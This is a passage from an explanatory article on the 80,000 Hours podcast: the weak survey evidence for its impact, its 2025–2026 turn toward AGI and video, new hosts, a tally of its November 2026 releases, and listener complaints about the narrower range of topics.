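Another question asked what had been important in getting people involved in effective altruism, however long ago. 80,000 Hours was mentioned by 59%, more than any other factor, but this figure again combined its programmes. The organisation was especially important to people who had joined recently. On the question about impact, this pattern seemed to come mainly from the website and, to a lesser extent, from advising.

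### Why the surveys cannot show what the podcast caused

Most people who answer these surveys found something that worked for them. Someone who heard 50 episodes and kept the same job has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about effective altruism or catastrophic risk. If 100 people in the field credited the podcast, that would be an impressive result from 1,000 regular listeners but a modest one from 50,000, and the surveys can't show which is the case.

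Recruitment adds to the problem, because 80,000 Hours itself directed 18.5% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting involved in effective altruism fell from 59% to 53%. The drop is modest, so the organisation's influence on the movement is probably real. But excluding those respondents can't correct for people who never took the survey, and Rethink Priorities says nobody knows how well its sample represents the community.

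The organisation's own surveys were more exposed to this bias. For one of them, 80,000 Hours contacted people it knew had changed their plans, had team leaders write personally to people their programmes had affected, and put a banner on the podcast page. It also told listeners in a four-minute episode, *Have we helped you have a bigger social impact?* (2019), that staff and donors needed their answers to decide whether services like the podcast should continue or expand. Fans of the show would naturally want to reply encouragingly.

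Even a perfectly representative survey would not show what people would have done without the podcast. Someone already worried about pandemics is more likely both to choose a three-hour interview on the subject and to take a job in biosecurity. The interview may have changed their decision, sped it up or made no difference to it. People find it hard to tell which of these happened years later, and most had several influences. On average, respondents to the EA Survey picked 2.7 factors for their recent impact and 3.7 for getting involved. Because respondents could pick more than one factor, the percentage who picked each one is not its share of the credit.

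People also disagree about whether this influence is good. One critic of using the EA Survey as evidence argued that 80,000 Hours ranks AI far above other causes and so pushes people away from career paths that other worldviews would rate highly. The survey team replied that supporters of many causes can value some of what the survey measures, such as helping people have more impact by their own standards. Both points are fair. A listener who leaves global health for AI safety might report a large positive influence, while someone who ranks those causes differently would count the move as a loss.

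80,000 Hours has firmer evidence for its services that deal directly with jobs than for the podcast. It knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through the job board in 2024. In the first part of 2025, its headhunting service recorded 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering. Those people might have found equally good work elsewhere, but each case involves a specific introduction that can be examined. The podcast's influence is harder to trace because a listener may hear an episode in an app, talk it over with friends and apply for a job two years later. Hutchinson also wants the show to affect decisions people make in their current jobs, which a count of career changes would miss.

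## The turn to AI and video, 2024 to 2026

According to the 80,000 Hours transcript of the 2021 interview, Harris did not want to find one day that 80% of the past year's episodes had been about AI, and he hoped to "avoid mistakes like that". In November 2025, Michelle Hutchinson, by then the podcast's director, wrote in *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that she expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future.

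80,000 Hours chose this imbalance on purpose, unlike the one Harris had been talking about. But he and Wiblin had also given reasons against it. Wiblin thought a show limited to a handful of top problems would become repetitive and less intellectually flexible. He also thought varied subjects drew in people who would then hear about problems they had never considered. Harris liked episodes on social media or criminal justice reform because they taught a way of thinking that listeners could use elsewhere, and he was less sure that an episode on AI did this. He added that the team could be wrong about its favourite causes.

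### The decision to focus on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff had since come to expect powerful AI much sooner. On 20 March 2025, the organisation and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, published *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. From then on, 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

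In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on its website, 80,000 Hours explained that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, far earlier than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It argued that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who acted quickly could still influence them, and that few were trying. The organisation called the decision a bet and acknowledged that some people would disagree because they expected AGI later or feared it less, and that others, whatever they thought about AI, would prefer its old approach of covering many causes.

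The decision affected the podcast more than some other programmes. Advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI risk, while the podcast still covered a variety of topics. The job board could keep listing global health jobs with little effect on its AI listings, but each article on another subject meant one fewer on AI. Interviews involve a similar choice because they take so much preparation.

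80,000 Hours still allowed other subjects on the show. It would keep the old episodes online and set a much higher bar for new material, based on how much it would help AI go better. An interview on engineered pandemics could qualify if AI made them more likely. A guest with no connection to AI might also qualify by bringing in a large enough audience, though the organisation listed this as a question it had yet to decide.

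Hutchinson also argued that more and more influential people had to make decisions about AI without any background in the technology, and that 80,000 Hours had been studying it for a decade. This was especially a reason for a podcast to cover AI. She wanted the show to inform what these people did in their existing jobs as well as where they chose to work next.

This also changed the show's intended audience. When a reader suggested aiming more at university students, Hutchinson replied that students were less of a focus because they take longer to be able to contribute. Someone who started a degree in autumn 2025 would graduate in 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time if AGI might arrive by 2030. 80,000 Hours had begun with a talk to students, so this was a large change, and the case for it depends heavily on the 2030 date.

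### Video, new hosts and a larger staff

In late 2024, some months before the AGI announcement, the podcast team adopted what 80,000 Hours calls a video-first strategy and began releasing filmed interviews. YouTube soon accounted for most of the time people spent with the show. Hutchinson said that YouTube viewers rarely find new episodes through a subscription, and that releasing more than one a week seemed to put them off much less than it would podcast subscribers. Both made it more attractive to release more episodes.

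In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours began looking for another host and a chief of staff. Wiblin had been hosting the show, managing the team and setting its strategy, and had led the search for new boards as the organisation separated from Effective Ventures. By the middle of the year, the team was considering three episodes a week, more emergency episodes and more famous guests. Three a week would be about 150 a year, compared with the 30 to 45 interviews a year the show had been releasing.

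Hutchinson had been running the advising programme, and moved to the podcast so that Wiblin could concentrate on recording. She had been a guest on three episodes, two of them about what people ask 80,000 Hours' advisers. In her November post she wrote that the hosts still did most of the research, planned the structure of their own episodes and handled much of the publicity. She wanted to hire people to take over a large part of this work. She said Wiblin had often felt he had to rush episodes out and could use far more time for research and editing.

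Zershaaneh Qureshi became the third host. She had spent three years in the water industry, mostly on desalination, then researched when transformative AI might arrive before joining 80,000 Hours as a researcher and writer. In a Forum post on 8 June, she told readers that they might have been hearing an unfamiliar voice for about six months, although she had done only a couple of episodes (Qureshi, 2026, *(Big reveal) Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast!*).

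Tom Reed joined as a host later in the year. According to his Lawfare profile, he had worked at GovAI, a research group on AI policy, and at the UK's AI Security Institute, where he helped test advanced models before their release. Both new hosts had worked on AI before joining the show, whereas Rodriguez had come from research on global catastrophes, charity evaluation and development programmes.

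80,000 Hours changed its description of the show in the same months. In March 2026, it still advertised conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", with Wiblin and Rodriguez as hosts. By 3 June, it promised the most important conversations about artificial intelligence and had added Qureshi as a host.

The production staff had also grown. Four people made the show in late 2021. 80,000 Hours credited four editors, a camera operator and two people for transcripts and the website on an interview released in March 2026. On a short video in November, it credited eight video editors, two producers and three people for coordination and support. One of the producers, Elizabeth Cox, had worked on transcripts in March. These credits list the production team in general, so they don't show that all 13 people worked on that video or that they were full-time.

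80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel separate from the podcast, in July 2025. Chana Messinger runs the video programme behind it and Aric Floyd presents. Its first long video, 34 minutes about a scenario of rapid AI development called "AI 2027", had nearly two million views within a week. Like the podcast, the channel is meant to change careers and spread ideas, but it uses scripted videos built around a presenter. Its success shows that 80,000 Hours can reach a mass audience with a video on AI, but is weak evidence that a three-hour interview could do the same.

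### What the show released in November 2026

AI was the main subject of two of the show's 16 episodes in 2017. In its archive up to July 2026, 80,000 Hours lists 90 of 277 episodes (32%) under AI. That share is an average over nine years. An episode can appear under several topics, so the 90 may include some that are only partly about AI.

By November 2026 the share was far higher. In this reference's own tally of eight consecutive releases on the main feed, starting on 5 November, AI was the main subject of every title and description (see table).

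| Released | Subject | Format | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Jeremie Harris on what would make Washington slow AI down | Cross-post from the podcast *NonZero* | |
| 6 November | Ten recommended episodes about AI | Guide to a separate feed | |
| 10 November | How China gets American chips and copies American models | Video essay by Rodriguez | 4 November |
| 12 November | METR's report on Anthropic | Video essay by Rodriguez | 9 November |
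| 13 November | The new US Congress | Monologue by Wiblin | 6 November |
| 16 November | Holden Karnofsky on 39 projects to improve the chances with AGI | Re-release from October 2025 | July 2025 |
| After 16 November | Julian Gewirtz on how Beijing sees the risks of AI | New interview by Reed | 2 October |
| Five days later | Paul Christiano's lectures on AI takeover | Edited lectures | Earlier in November |

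Only one of the eight releases was a new interview. The eight are a small sample from a busy month, and the show's mix may be different at other times.

The short pieces were also much faster to make. Rodriguez recorded the METR video on a Monday and 80,000 Hours released it that Thursday, while Reed's interview with Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, took more than six weeks to come out. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as in the previous year, largely because AI was doing more of the work. In about 15 minutes, Rodriguez explained the findings and the strongest reasons to think METR might be wrong, and pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the report.

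Wiblin recorded his monologue on Congress three days after midterm elections that had gone very well for the Democrats. According to the show notes, he thought strong AI laws were still unlikely because they lacked the two-thirds support in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. He suggested starting with measures that both parties already liked, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies guard their models against theft. One of his more ambitious ideas was to make companies wait at least six months after training a model before using it internally, so that new models could not immediately help build the next ones.

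Both pieces depart from Wiblin's earlier preference for episodes that would stay useful, though he had made exceptions for events like COVID-19. If AGI could arrive within a few years, AI news may deserve the same exception, but an exception that lasts for years is in effect a new policy. The Congress monologue partly meets the old standard, because its second half could remain useful for some time. Wiblin expected that only another shocking incident would produce serious limits on AI, and he wanted people to have proposals ready by then.

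Episodes made quickly can also date quickly. Rodriguez's video on China needed an update at the beginning because news about Nvidia's chief executive, who features in it, came out four days after she recorded it. The Karnofsky interview, by contrast, was more than a year old when 80,000 Hours re-released it as "more relevant than ever". It runs for well over four hours and is the kind of episode the old rule was meant to produce.

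Christiano's lectures are harder to classify. He had given them over three nights that month as the Hinton Lectures, which the AI Safety Foundation produced. The podcast team edited them into a single release of about two hours, with an introduction by Wiblin. Christiano helped to invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and argued that developers should probably slow down now. Harris had considered it essential to the show that someone interrupt to ask for examples or raise objections, and nobody does that in a lecture. Listeners could compare the lectures with Christiano's long interview in episode 44, when he worked at OpenAI and talked about how the company was developing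 solutions to AI alignment.

### The listeners who missed the old show

Many of the comments on Hutchinson's 2025 post came from people who had loved the podcast but now listened to it less. One listener, Matt, thought AI was critically important but already spent plenty of time on it at work. He had also stopped sharing episodes with friends outside effective altruism, because most of them were sick of hearing about AI. He thought many of them would have enjoyed three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Wiblin had made much the same point in 2021 about the value of varied subjects.

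Others agreed. One had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. Another, who worked in AI and cared about safety, found the AI episodes repetitive. A third missed the interviews with Rachel Glennerster on market shaping and Karen Levy on designing development programmes, which had permanently changed that person's thinking. They also wanted to hear about AI from people of other countries, faiths and classes, because the guests seemed to come from much the same narrow group as the people building the technology. Hutchinson answered that the show would still occasionally make episodes like those with Glennerster and Levy, but fewer than before.

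Wiblin replied that he had independently begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive that year. But he did not expect it to interest Forum readers as much as it once had, because the team now had a different theory of how the show would do good.

Matt thought the podcast had become less interesting to people in general, and said he was not asking for a show that pleased the Forum. As a result, he thought, it would reach only people who already believed AI was very important. If the aim was to inform decision-makers, he would have expected the largest gains among those who were not AI specialists or had not yet formed a view, but he thought they would never start listening.

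Wiblin gave two answers. The first was that a show can be useful without persuading anyone. He thought the AI Policy Podcast was much less interesting than his own show used to be, yet very influential. People become convinced about AI for many reasons and then need good information, and specialists need to understand hard questions better. The second was that YouTube works differently from podcast apps. An interview that goes over familiar arguments about AGI may bore a regular subscriber, but if it does this very well, YouTube may recommend it to strangers, and it may persuade some of them.

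The first answer is sound if enough of the right people listen, which download and viewing figures don't measure. The second depends on whom YouTube recommends the videos to. It could easily recommend them mostly to people who already watch videos about AI, in which case Matt would be right even if the audience grew. Hutchinson admitted that the YouTube audience might be much worse than the audience elsewhere, and said the team might then put quality ahead of quantity.

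The comments are limited evidence too, because they come from a few devoted listeners on a Forum for effective altruists, who had the most reason to miss the old show. The team also sends an advisory group a short survey after each release, but Qureshi invited Forum readers to join the group and asked them to rate only episodes they would have listened to or watched anyway. Their answers can help the team improve episodes for the existing audience, but like the career surveys, these surveys leave out people who have stopped listening or never began.

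Wiblin largely agreed with Matt in the end. He wrote that the show had "swung too far away" from what people liked about it, and that he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. A year later, the show covered a fairly wide range of topics within AI, including Chinese politics and the workings of Congress. Its range outside AI had narrowed further, at least judging by the new description and the November releases. The four-hour compilation on global health in spring 2026 was an exception, but it drew on old interviews.

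#### The missing sceptics

One commenter asked for guests who doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to AGI. The commenter cited Toby Ord's recent episode as a good example, because Ord was as central to effective altruism as anyone but questioned trends in AI progress that many in the movement took for granted. The commenter proposed five more guests: the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun; Jeff Hawkins of Numenta; and Edan Meyer, an academic. The commenter argued that even if the hosts were 95% sure these guests were wrong, they would find the weaknesses in their own case by talking to them, and could then persuade others more easily.

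80,000 Hours now lists "skeptics" among the people the show interviews, but none of the five sceptics the commenter suggested appears in its index of guests up to July 2026 or among the November releases. Some may have declined, since the commenter warned that the three most famous would be hard to get. All five guests Hutchinson announced in her post are in the index, and two, Ajeya Cotra and Robert Long, had been on the show before. Hutchinson also mentioned debates as a possible new format, which would suit sceptical guests, but none of the eight November releases was a debate.

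The sharpest dissent that month came from Jeremie Harris, who runs the company Gladstone AI and was more alarmed than most. He has spent six years betting that AI will keep improving as developers scale it up, and said he had expected everyone to be dead by now. In the cross-posted conversation, he accused Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, of discouraging outsiders from briefing the US government about AI. 80,000 Hours told listeners that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder and that not everyone would remember the history as Harris did. Wiblin shared the conversation anyway, which shows some willingness to air criticism of the funder. But Harris was objecting to how people had responded to the danger, and he had no doubt that it was real.
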